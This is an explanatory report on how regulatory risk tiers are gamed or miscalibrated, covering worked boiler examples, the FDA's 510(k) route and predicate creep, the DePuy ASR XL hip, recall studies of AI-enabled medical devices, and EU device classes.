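# How risk tiers in medicine, finance and other regulated sectors have been gamed or miscalibrated, and the lessons for AI oversight

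## How a risk tier is assigned and how it can fail

A risk tier is a category in a rule that determines how heavy the duties on a product, firm or activity are. Medical regulators put bandages and heart valves in different classes. Bank regulators require more capital against a risky loan than against a safe one, and aviation authorities require more evidence about a flight control than about a reading lamp. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts artificial intelligence systems in much the same way, and some AI developers have written tiers into their own safety policies. These schemes all assume that the items in the tiers with lighter duties are less dangerous. This assumption can be wrong because of cheating or error, or because the boundary between tiers is badly placed, even if everyone respects it.

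### Why regulators use tiers

Most regulators have too few staff to enforce all their rules. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, counted about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 locations at the Care Quality Commission, which oversees health and social care in England, so somebody has to choose which locations to visit. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, point out that regulators have always made such choices, and that a risk-based scheme brings them into the open and gives regulators a method. The OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* gives the official justification for this approach, which is that removing every risk is neither possible nor necessarily in citizens' interest.

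The other reason is that duties cost regulated firms money, which is hard to defend when a duty prevents little harm. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, sums up the idea as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules" and traces it to the EU treaties, which forbid the Union to do more than its objectives require. Economists reach a similar conclusion by considering administrative costs. *Optimal coverage of an emission tax*, by De Cara, Henry and Jayet, shows that exempting small emitters makes a tax less cost-effective at cutting emissions but saves the expense of monitoring and verifying them, and that the best threshold balances that loss against the saving.

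Much of the academic writing on risk-based regulation is about which firms inspectors visit and how often. The tiers in medical device, banking and AI law also determine what the firm itself must do, so the firm has much more at stake in the tier assignment.

### The four parts of a tiered rule

Ideally, a tiered rule would measure risk itself, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Risk can't be measured directly, so rule-writers pick a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for it. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) lists rules from several countries that apply a cutoff to one number, such as a plant's potential to emit or the number of customers a water supplier serves. Other regulators build a score from several features, usually the inherent danger of the activity adjusted for how well the firm manages it. According to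 Black and Baldwin, Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied the management score by three to give firms a reason to improve. The choice of feature is partly political. Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in a later article, *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, that a risk never reaches the agenda if nobody has recognised it as one.

The classifier, whoever assigns the tier, may be the regulator, a third party that the firm pays, or the firm itself (self-classification). Self-classification can go wrong even when the firm is honest. Black and Baldwin describe how Britain's financial regulator asked firms to demonstrate that they were treating customers fairly, and firms responded with customer satisfaction surveys. The regulator objected that customers who cannot judge an investment product may be content with an unsuitable one. The firms had measured the chance that a customer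 would come back, and saw no difference between that and suitability.

Each tier also carries duties. Some regulators use three bands, like traffic lights; Britain's financial regulator had fifteen categories. A high tier signals urgency, but it does not show which duty would help. Black and Baldwin imagine two firms. Spending £5,000 on enforcement would cut the first firm's risk from 80 units to 20, but the second's only from 90 to 70. A regulator who targets the highest score would spend the money on the second firm and remove 20 units of risk instead of 60.

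Last, the rule needs a procedure for changing both an item's tier and the boundaries between tiers. Ebers considers this essential because nobody can reliably assess a new technology's risks before it is used. Many schemes lack a good procedure. Most risk scores record only the current risk, although Canada's banking regulator required its supervisors to note whether a firm's risk was rising or falling, and over what period. Where moving a boundary requires an act of parliament, the boundary may stay unchanged for years.

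### What can go wrong

Suppose a country sorts domestic boilers by volume. A boiler above 100 litres needs an independent test and yearly inspections, while the maker of a smaller one only has to declare it safe.

*Misclassification* means placing an item in the wrong tier under the rule's own terms, whether by mistake or on purpose. For example, a maker misclassifies a 120-litre boiler by filing it as a 95-litre one.

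*Gaming* means changing a product, its paperwork or a risk estimate to reach a lighter tier without a matching fall in risk. Our maker might fit a plastic insert that reduces the volume to 99 litres for the measurement, knowing that every installer will remove it. A maker who reaches a lighter tier by redesigning the boiler to be safer is serving the rule's purpose.

*Regulatory arbitrage* is legal gaming that exploits a gap between the rule's measure of risk and the actual risk. If the rule treats each tank separately, the maker can put two linked 60-litre tanks in one casing and truthfully report each as 60 litres, even though the household has 120 litres of hot water under pressure.

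*Miscalibration* means that the tiers' boundaries or duties do not fit the actual risk, even when everyone classifies honestly. If explosions depend mainly on pressure, tiers based on size place a small high-pressure boiler too low and a large low-pressure tank too high. The tank's buyers then pay for tests that prevent almost nothing.

*Drift* is a growing mismatch between tiers and risk as products, practice or the rules change. The 100-litre line may have been sensible when all small boilers ran at low pressure. Twenty years later, better steel lets them run at five times that pressure, but the line is still at 100 litres.

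These failures call for different remedies. Stiffer penalties may discourage the false filing, but they do nothing about the twin tanks, which are legal, or the high-pressure boiler, whose maker complied with the rule.

### When under-classifying pays

A firm that cares only about money will under-classify when

S > C + p × F

where S is the cost of the duties it saves, C the cost of changing the classification (redesign, new paperwork, lost sales), p the chance of detection and F the penalty, including any recall.

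The boiler maker with the plastic insert would pay £900,000 over the life of the model in the heavy tier and £100,000 in the light tier, so S is £800,000. Designing and fitting the insert costs £150,000. The regulator has a 5% chance of noticing, and the fine and recall would cost £4 million, so the expected penalty is £200,000. The insert and the expected penalty together come to £350,000, which leaves the maker an expected gain of £450,000. To remove the incentive, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 16% or the penalty above £13 million. With the twin tanks, the expected penalty is zero. If that redesign also costs £150,000, the maker gains £650,000, and only a change in the rule or in the size of the step between tiers will alter that.

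The inequality leaves out conscience, reputation and lawsuits, all of which restrain real firms, but it does show why a sharp step in duties tempts the firms near the line most. Suppose that a maker can lawfully shrink a boiler at a cost of £20,000 per litre in lost sales. Shrinking a 105-litre design to the 100-litre line costs £100,000 and avoids £800,000 in compliance costs. At 140 litres the cost and the saving are equal, and at 180 litres shrinking costs twice what it saves. Makers can therefore save money by shrinking any design between 100 and 140 litres, although a boiler of 100 litres is hardly safer than one of 105. If compliance costs instead rose evenly from nothing at 100 litres to £800,000 at 200, each litre removed would save £8,000 and still cost £20,000, so makers would have no financial reason to shrink their boilers. Unfortunately, many duties, such as independent testing,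 can't be increased gradually.

Activity can also move from one firm to another. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that small exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption shifts harmful business to them. Kaplow also finds that a firm's incentive to cut output and become exempt can be too weak as well as too strong, so shrinking below a threshold is not always a loss.

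For AI, the same suspicion so far rests mostly on argument. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects developers to split up or rebrand systems to stay under regulatory thresholds and regards this as a rational response to competition, but offers no data on how often it happens.

### How under-classification comes to light

When the proxy is a number, a simple chart may show how firms respond to it. Bunching is an unusual pile-up of firms or products just on the side of a threshold where the rules are lighter. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* explains how to measure it. A researcher counts the firms or products in each narrow size band, sets aside the bands near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates what the distribution would have looked like without the rule, and the excess above it is the bunching. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions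 in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Oumarou (2024) used a related test on California's carbon market, which exempts firms below an emissions threshold, and found significant clustering near the threshold once the rule was in force.

A pile-up shows that firms respond to the line, but not how they respond. Some may have lied and others may have shrunk. Designers might also favour 100 litres even without the rule because it is a round number, which is why data from before the rule are so useful. A weak pile-up is also poor evidence that firms did not respond. Firms cannot always hit a target exactly, and simulations in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the usual methods may then underestimate the response.

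Another approach is to compare the assigned tier with what happened later. If items in the light tier cause as many injuries per unit as those in the heavy tier, that suggests the tiers are wrong, although heavy duties that work will also make the heavy tier look safe. Serious harm is often too rare to count, so researchers use later expert judgments instead. Griffiths and colleagues did this for English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The Care Quality Commission had combined about 150 indicators to place each trust in one of six risk bands, and large expert teams then inspected and rated the trusts on site. Over 103 inspections, the teams found that 43 trusts from the three low-risk bands were performing poorly and 11 from the high-risk bands were performing well. The bands were right 47.6% of the time. Labelling every trust high-risk would have been right about 80%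 of the time, because inspectors found that about four in five trusts were performing poorly.

Regulators can run this check on their own staff. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed their old assessments, a practice called back-testing, and found that supervisors routinely overestimated the quality of firms' controls by about 30%. One regulator changed its scoring weights to allow for the bias.

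A quicker test is to have two classifiers assign a tier to the same item. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. A single disagreement doesn't show which, but if the classifier who bears the cost of the duties repeatedly assigns the lower tier, chance is unlikely to explain it. This test suits banks because several of them may rate the same borrower (see "Bank capital when banks estimate their own risk"). Two classifiers can also agree and both be wrong if they use the same flawed method.

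Finally, inspectors can check whether an item is in the right tier. But a risk-based regulator sends its inspectors mainly to the high tiers, and an under-classified item sits in a lower one. A 2005 British government review led by Philip Hampton therefore recommended that regulators always make a small share of their inspections at random. Black and Baldwin agree, provided that the inspectors look beyond the usual checklist. An inspector who only measures the volume of a randomly chosen boiler will catch a false filing but miss a problem with the pressure.

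### What the theory predicts

Black and Baldwin's central prediction is "model myopia", in which officials grow attached to risk indicators drawn from past experience, and following the framework becomes the safest choice for their careers. Officials then don't notice when the framework drifts away from the actual risks, because comparing this year's scores with last year's tests the model only within its own assumptions. The comparison also misses firms that comply creatively and harms that no rule covers. Officials can also game the scores. In the bottom tier, many small failures, each too minor to merit attention, can add up to a large harm.

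*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) gives a reason why tier boundaries may be wrong from the start. It separates societal risks, which threaten the public, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator. Black and Baldwin give an example from related work by Rothstein, in which a rail regulator may focus on preventing a crash with many deaths, which would ruin its reputation, and neglect common minor accidents that together kill as many people or more.

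Prediction is even harder when the harm is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 products are dangerous, and a screening method catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The heavy tier will then hold nine dangerous products and about 500 harmless ones. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about psychiatric assessments of violence, and concludes that risk-based regulation works only under fairly demanding conditions. The goals must be clear, people must be able to agree on the trade-offs between them, and regulators must be able to assess risk reliably and match sanctions to it. The public and politicians must also tolerate some bad outcomes, which they often promise to do beforehand but forget once one occurs.

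None of this proves that risk tiers fail. Black and Baldwin note that banks in Australia and Canada, whose regulators had well-developed systems of risk-based supervision, came through the financial crisis of 2007–9 far better than banks in other Western countries, although many people blamed the same kind of supervision for Britain's bank collapses.

A finer measure of risk may correct the miscalibration that crude proxies cause, but it can also make a rule harder to enforce. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, argues that governments often ban or cap an activity because violations are easier to catch that way, even when a tax would let the most valuable uses continue. Suppose that proving a violation is worth 10 to an official's career and takes effort worth 4. If a shop opens on a day when the law forbids it, anyone walking past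 can see the offence, and the official will pursue it. If the law instead taxes that day's sales, the official must first find out whether the shop paid, which takes further effort worth perhaps 8. The total of 12 exceeds the reward, so nobody investigates and the better-designed rule goes unenforced.

Regulators face a similar choice when they set tiers. A neighbour or competitor could check a boiler's volume in a few minutes, but checking the maker's model of explosion risk takes specialists, whom the regulator may not have. Where enforcement is weak, sorting boilers by volume may protect people better, even though it puts some in the wrong tier. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that crude limits encourage people to find ways around them. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western counterparties. But Glaeser and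 Shleifer argue that a more elaborate scheme can do even worse where enforcement is poor.

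## Medical device classes in the United States

Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, assign each type of device to a class, without a fixed cutoff like the 100-litre line for boilers. They then decide whether a new product belongs to an existing type, mostly by comparing it with a product already on sale. The FDA therefore uses resemblance as a proxy for risk. This saves a lot of work, because the FDA need not assess each new thermometer from scratch. But resemblance to an older product is poor evidence of safety if nobody tested the older product either.

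### Three classes and two routes to market

Congress created the classes in 1976. *Medical Devices* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, sets out their definitions. Class I holds devices for which general controls, such as good manufacturing practice, are enough. Tongue depressors and elastic bandages are examples. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also need special controls, such as a patient registry or an FDA guideline. Class III holds devices that sustain life, are important in preventing serious harm to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, but only if too little is known to say that general and special controls would make them safe. Pacemakers and replacement heart valves are in this class. A hazardous device that is well understood can therefore be in Class II. Kidney dialysis systems are one example.

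The FDA does most of the classifying. By 2014 it had issued more than 1,800 regulations, each covering a type of device, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defence of the system by a lawyer at a Washington firm. Manufacturers may decide for themselves that a product belongs to one of the Class I types that need no review, though the FDA can overrule them. A product that fits no existing type starts in Class III, but its maker can ask the FDA to create a new type in a lower class.

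Manufacturers listed roughly 50,000 devices with the FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Two-thirds needed no review before sale, about 31% had come through 510(k) clearance, and 1% had come through premarket approval. Premarket approval, the route meant for Class III, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually including clinical data, and the FDA inspects the factory first. 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, is the lighter route. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an already marketed device that did not itself need premarket approval.

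Manufacturers must do much more to get premarket approval than 510(k) clearance. The FDA estimated that in 2005 it spent about $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) submission and $870,000 reviewing an application for premarket approval. In 2009 its standard fees for manufacturers were $3,693 for a 510(k) submission and $200,725 for a premarket approval application. Many firms save more by avoiding a clinical trial. Shapiro reports that the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions.

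An FDA reviewer decides equivalence in stages. The maker must name a legally marketed predicate, and the new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the reviewer asks whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If so, the device is not equivalent and stays in Class III. Otherwise, the maker must show, with test data where necessary, that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. GAO estimated from a sample of files that about 1% of the Class II and III submissions decided in 2005 to 2007 had a new intended use and about 15% had new technology. The FDA cleared 95% of them.

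Whether a device qualifies for the lighter route can depend heavily on how broadly the reviewer describes its intended use. Cytori made two devices for extracting stem cells from fat and compared them with devices that harvest cells from blood and bone marrow. It described their shared use as deriving cells from tissue. The FDA treated extracting cells from fat as a different use and refused clearance, and in 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency's judgment. A broader description would have put the same devices on the lighter route.

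### How small differences add up

A newly cleared device can itself serve as a predicate. Until 1990, a manufacturer had to trace the chain of predicates back to a device sold before the 1976 law, but Congress then dropped that requirement. GAO pointed out that a manufacturer could compare a device submitted in 2008 with the twentieth version of a device sold before 1976.

Suppose the original is an implant that fails within five years in 2% of patients. A manufacturer changes the coating, and the true failure rate rises to 2.5%. Laboratory tests don't detect the increase, and the FDA clears the new version. Another firm uses it as a predicate and alters the shape, which adds another half a percentage point. After twenty such changes the failure rate is 12%, although every reviewer compared two devices that seemed equally safe.

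Clinical trials would not help much if each one covered a single step. A trial would need nearly 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 2.5% from 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Distinguishing the twentieth version from the original would take only about 100 in each group, but 510(k) doesn't require that comparison. Real devices need not get worse in this way, and many changes improve them, but the procedure would look much the same in either case.

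A manufacturer can also cite several predicates and combine features not previously used together. FDA guidance from 2014 limits this by requiring the comparison with each predicate to meet the whole definition of equivalence. The gradual movement away from the original device is often called *predicate creep*. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reviews earlier criticism that loose definitions of "intended use" have let the FDA clear greatly altered or novel devices as equivalent to old ones.

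Shapiro replies that manufacturers rarely use old predicates. In a sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, the median predicate was under four and a half years old. Firms have a reason to pick a close match, because the FDA asks for more data as the differences between the devices grow. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies compare new devices with very old ones, but a weaker answer to the charge of drift, because a recent predicate shortens the latest step but not the whole chain. At four and a half years a step, a device cleared in 2016 would be about nine steps away from 1976.

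### Class III devices on the lighter route

The 1976 law let Class III devices of types already on sale, and later devices equivalent to them, use 510(k) until the FDA either moved the type to a lower class or issued a regulation requiring premarket approval. Congress meant this exception to be temporary. By the late 1980s the FDA had still not dealt with many of the types, and in 1990 Congress told it to decide on their classes by December 1995. The FDA published a strategy in 1994, without completion dates.

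GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions through 510(k) and cleared 228 of them, or 67%. Over the same period the FDA approved 170 original applications for premarket approval, so more new Class III submissions succeeded through the temporary 510(k) route than through the one Congress had intended. The 228 clearances covered 24 types of device. The FDA's databases listed 66% of the clearances as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with 25% of Class II clearances. Thirty-nine of the 228 were for device types that the FDA had described in 1994 as an unreasonably high risk to public health.

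Reviewers did reject these devices more often, finding 29% of the Class III submissions not equivalent, compared with 3% of the Class II submissions. The health department told GAO that since 1994 the FDA had dealt with most of the device types left over from 1976. But 20 of the 24 types could still use 510(k) in October 2008, and officials gave no date for finishing.

The devices were correctly placed in the highest class under the law, and manufacturers who used 510(k) were obeying the rules. But the heavy duties meant to come with that class had never taken effect.

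### The DePuy ASR XL hip

One of the 24 types was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a version called the ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA files to trace the ASR XL's predicates, their predicates, and so on. It identifies 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves.

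The clearance rested on three features: the surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the size of the ball, which was similar to earlier ones but larger. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a summary of the article by a professional society for regulatory specialists, each feature had a precedent in some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The chain of earlier devices went back to three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using them because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

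The poor record of those earlier devices did not disqualify the later ones based on them. A device stops being a valid predicate only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds that it breaks the law, so a device that its maker has quietly withdrawn still counts. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the centre to accept such predicates.

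In some patients, the ASR's two surfaces shed fine metal particles as they wore, which caused pain and raised the level of metal in the blood. The evidence came from national registries, which record joint replacements and any later operations to replace the implant, called revisions. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British press coverage, dates the Australian registry's first report of high revision rates for the ASR line to 2007, the year before the American clearance. The registry reported a high rate for the ASR XL specifically in September 2008. DePuy recalled the XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the average for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide. Longer follow-up found more failures. *The 10-year outcomes of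 the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) reports 18 revisions among 74 hips at one Chinese hospital after an average of about seven years.

Ardaugh and colleagues say only that a trial for premarket approval might have stopped the implant, because the difference from conventional hips was already visible in the Australian data after nine months. Many such trials don't last much longer than that, so one of ordinary length could have ended just as the problem was appearing. But a trial would at least have tested the whole combination in patients before general sale, which no earlier step in the chain had done.

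The FDA changed the rule slowly. In August 2001, a panel of its advisers recommended that metal-on-metal hips stay in Class III because too little was known to write special controls for them. In May 2011, after the worldwide recall, the agency ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had the implants. In January 2013, it proposed to require premarket approval, and FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) made the requirement final. Manufacturers had until 18 May 2016 to apply or stop selling. That was almost 40 years after Congress enacted the exception and nearly 15 years after the panel's advice.

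The same order describes a legal drawback of the lighter route. In 1996 the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over the design of a device cleared through 510(k). In 2008 it blocked such claims over a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had fixed that device's specifications in detail. A manufacturer on the lighter route therefore needs less evidence but is more exposed to lawsuits. The FDA declined to say how the two rulings would apply to the hips.

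### What happens to devices with recalled predicates

The ASR XL is a single case, and critics chose it because it went badly. Two studies published in January 2023 looked for a broader pattern in recalls. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite direction from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, with a high probability of grave harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

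*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. The researchers used an algorithm to extract predicates from public documents and followed recalls to the end of 2020, counting the moderately serious Class II recalls as well. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the devices. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), an increase equal to about 80% of the average rate. Fewer than 1% of devices cited such predicates, and 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

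Everhart and colleagues also found that recalls were somewhat more common when a device cited more predicates, which fits the worry about combining features. Recalls were slightly less common when the newest predicate was older, which counts against the view that old predicates are the main problem. One possible explanation is that an older predicate's faults have had more time to emerge.

The two estimates, 6.4 times and about 1.8 times, measure different things, so they need not agree. But neither shows that the recalled predicate caused the later recall. Some types of device, such as those that keep patients alive, may be recalled more often in every generation, and matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Eric Henry, an adviser at a law firm, says in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023), a trade news report on the two studies, that a recall often means a correction,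 after which the product is safe again. A recall may also result from a manufacturing change made long after clearance, which has nothing to do with equivalence.

A recall also happens only if somebody notices a fault and acts on it, so a careful manufacturer that corrects every small defect may accumulate more recalls than a careless one. The ASR XL was already on sale in the United States when the Australian registry reported its high revision rate, but a count of American recalls would not have included it for another two years.

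Tracing a device's ancestry can overstate its risk. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* mapped 2,118 hip devices and found that 32 of 51 recent ones had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for its design. But some devices in the network had more than 200 descendants, and with so many links, a product can be distantly related to a failed design without sharing the part that failed.

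### Does equivalence suit most devices?

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that the FDA had asked to review 510(k), advised scrapping it. The Institute argued that comparing a new device with an earlier one cannot serve as an evaluation of safety and effectiveness if nobody systematically evaluated the earlier one. It saw no public health crisis from unsafe devices, however, and did not claim that any particular product on the market was unsafe.

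Shapiro emphasizes that concession. In his view, the Institute described the process as it was in the early 1980s, when a submission might be a short narrative. Since then, Congress has written the definition of equivalence into law, and manufacturers may submit thousands of pages of test results. Reviewers often ask for data on problems that have emerged with earlier devices of the same type. The FDA can also move a whole type of device into a higher class, as it proposed in 2014 for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse. Shapiro compares the system to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions instead of reasoning from first principles in every case.

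The cost figures support this view. The FDA issued 2,895 clearances in fiscal year 2013. Based on the agency's 2005 cost estimates, reviewing that many devices would cost about $53 million through 510(k) and $2.5 billion through premarket approval, excluding what manufacturers would spend on trials. Most of that money would be spent on products whose risks doctors already understand well.

Shapiro also criticizes a 2011 study of the most serious recalls, which found that 71% involved devices from the 510(k) route and 19% devices with premarket approval. About 98% of reviewed devices come through 510(k), so devices with premarket approval had roughly 13 times as many serious recalls relative to their numbers. Shapiro concludes that 510(k) does better on the study's own measure, though he concedes in a footnote that nobody had controlled for the greater danger of Class III devices. A pacemaker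 would probably have more serious recalls than a thermometer whichever route each had taken, so the figures are weak evidence of what stricter review achieves.

More recent data show that premarket approval does not guarantee safety. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Mooghali and colleagues, who followed 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had been subject to a serious recall and 10% to a Class I recall. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Trial design seemed to matter. Of the devices approved on trials without any control group, 33% later had Class I recalls, compared with 6% of those tested alongside a control group. Most other features of the devices and their trials did little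 to predict recalls, and the researchers concluded that monitoring after sale is essential.

Serious recalls are also rare overall. Researchers quoted by Healio (2024), a medical news service, said that about 1% of FDA-authorised devices have Class I recalls, but that these recalls affect millions of patients and take years to resolve.

The defence is convincing for devices whose faults show up in laboratory tests or soon after use begins. It is weaker for implants, which may take years to fail and which surgeons can remove only by operating again. Shapiro sets the metal hips aside as a transitional problem, since they belonged in Class III and should have needed premarket approval. But GAO's figures include about 2,600 Class II clearances in five years for devices flagged as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk. Such devices will still be cleared through 510(k) after the last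 Class III exception ends.

### Devices that use artificial intelligence

Most medical software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has also come through the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. The FDA had cleared 97% of them through 510(k), and three-quarters were for radiology. Public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices, stated that there had been none for 24%, and gave no information for the remaining 20%. Only 12 of the studies were identifiably randomised.

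The list has grown quickly since. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices by December 2025. They could link 34 to registered trials, of which three measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and would miss any trial not linked there. A program that measures organ volume on a scan may also not need a trial that measures deaths.

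*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Being made by a publicly traded company was a stronger predictor, with 5.9 times the odds.

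*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Recalls were again less common among tested devices, affecting 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of the gap disappears once a statistical model accounts for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The 95% credible intervals, or ranges of plausible values, overlap almost entirely, running from 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and from 1.6% to 16.8% without one.

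Hardware was the clearest predictor of recall in the model. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software, and the adjusted hazard of recall was about 4.5 times as high for the combined products (1.9 to 10.7). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which may explain part of their result. The two samples also overlap heavily, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. Missing clinical evidence may well raise the risk of recall, but 43 recalled devices are too few to estimate by how much.

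Recalls may be an especially poor measure for software, because a wrong prediction leaves no broken part to send back. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which is used at more than half of American hospitals. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. Someone has to compare the alerts with what later happened to the patients to detect such a failure.

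### Software that is not a device at all

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software from the three device classes. This software helps clinicians decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four conditions for the exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records, and must be intended to support health professionals or give them recommendations. The professionals must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

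The last condition treats a human's ability to check the software as a sign of low risk. If a program suggests a drug and lists the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, a doctor can catch a mistake. But a busy doctor may not, since people tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, a habit that researchers call automation bias. The legal test is what the software is intended to make possible, which may differ from what doctors do in practice. A developer could therefore meet the condition by adding a page of reasons that few doctors open, with little change in the risk.

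The FDA narrowed the exclusion in guidance from 2022. Software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a set of options, generally counted as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary, records complaints that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute. A developer could also game the old test by adding a second option that no doctor would choose.

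The FDA relaxed its position in guidance issued on 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", provided the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for a change of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

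The change removes the reason to add a dummy option and spares developers a review when only one answer is medically sensible. It also lets developers make the initial judgment about whether a case is of that kind. A wrong judgment would be hard to find because developers who consider their software exempt need not submit it to the FDA. Researchers therefore have no official list of these products to sample, whereas they had one for the 903 devices on the AI list.

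## Medical device classes in Europe

The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for medical devices. A manufacturer classifies its own product under rules in the legislation and, for anything above the lowest class, usually hires a certification company to check its work before sale. The class therefore largely determines whether anyone outside the firm looks at the device before patients use it.

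### Four classes and the notified bodies

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes Class I as low risk, Class IIa as low to medium, Class IIb as medium to high and Class III as high. Wheelchairs are usually in Class I, hearing aids in IIa, ventilators in IIb and heart valves in III. A device's class depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do and how inherently dangerous it is, for example whether it stays inside the body.

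The manufacturer of a Class I device writes a technical file, declares that the device meets the law and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. An outsider checks the device only if it is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, and then checks only that aspect. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national authority has approved to assess devices. For Classes IIa and IIb, the notified body generally audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical files for a sample of its products. For Class III, it reads the file for every product.

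The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its device. A strict notified body may therefore lose customers to a lenient one, although the authorities can withdraw their approval from a body that is too lax. Before the EU tightened the rules in 2017, notified bodies differed widely in how thoroughly they examined clinical evidence, as some of them acknowledged.

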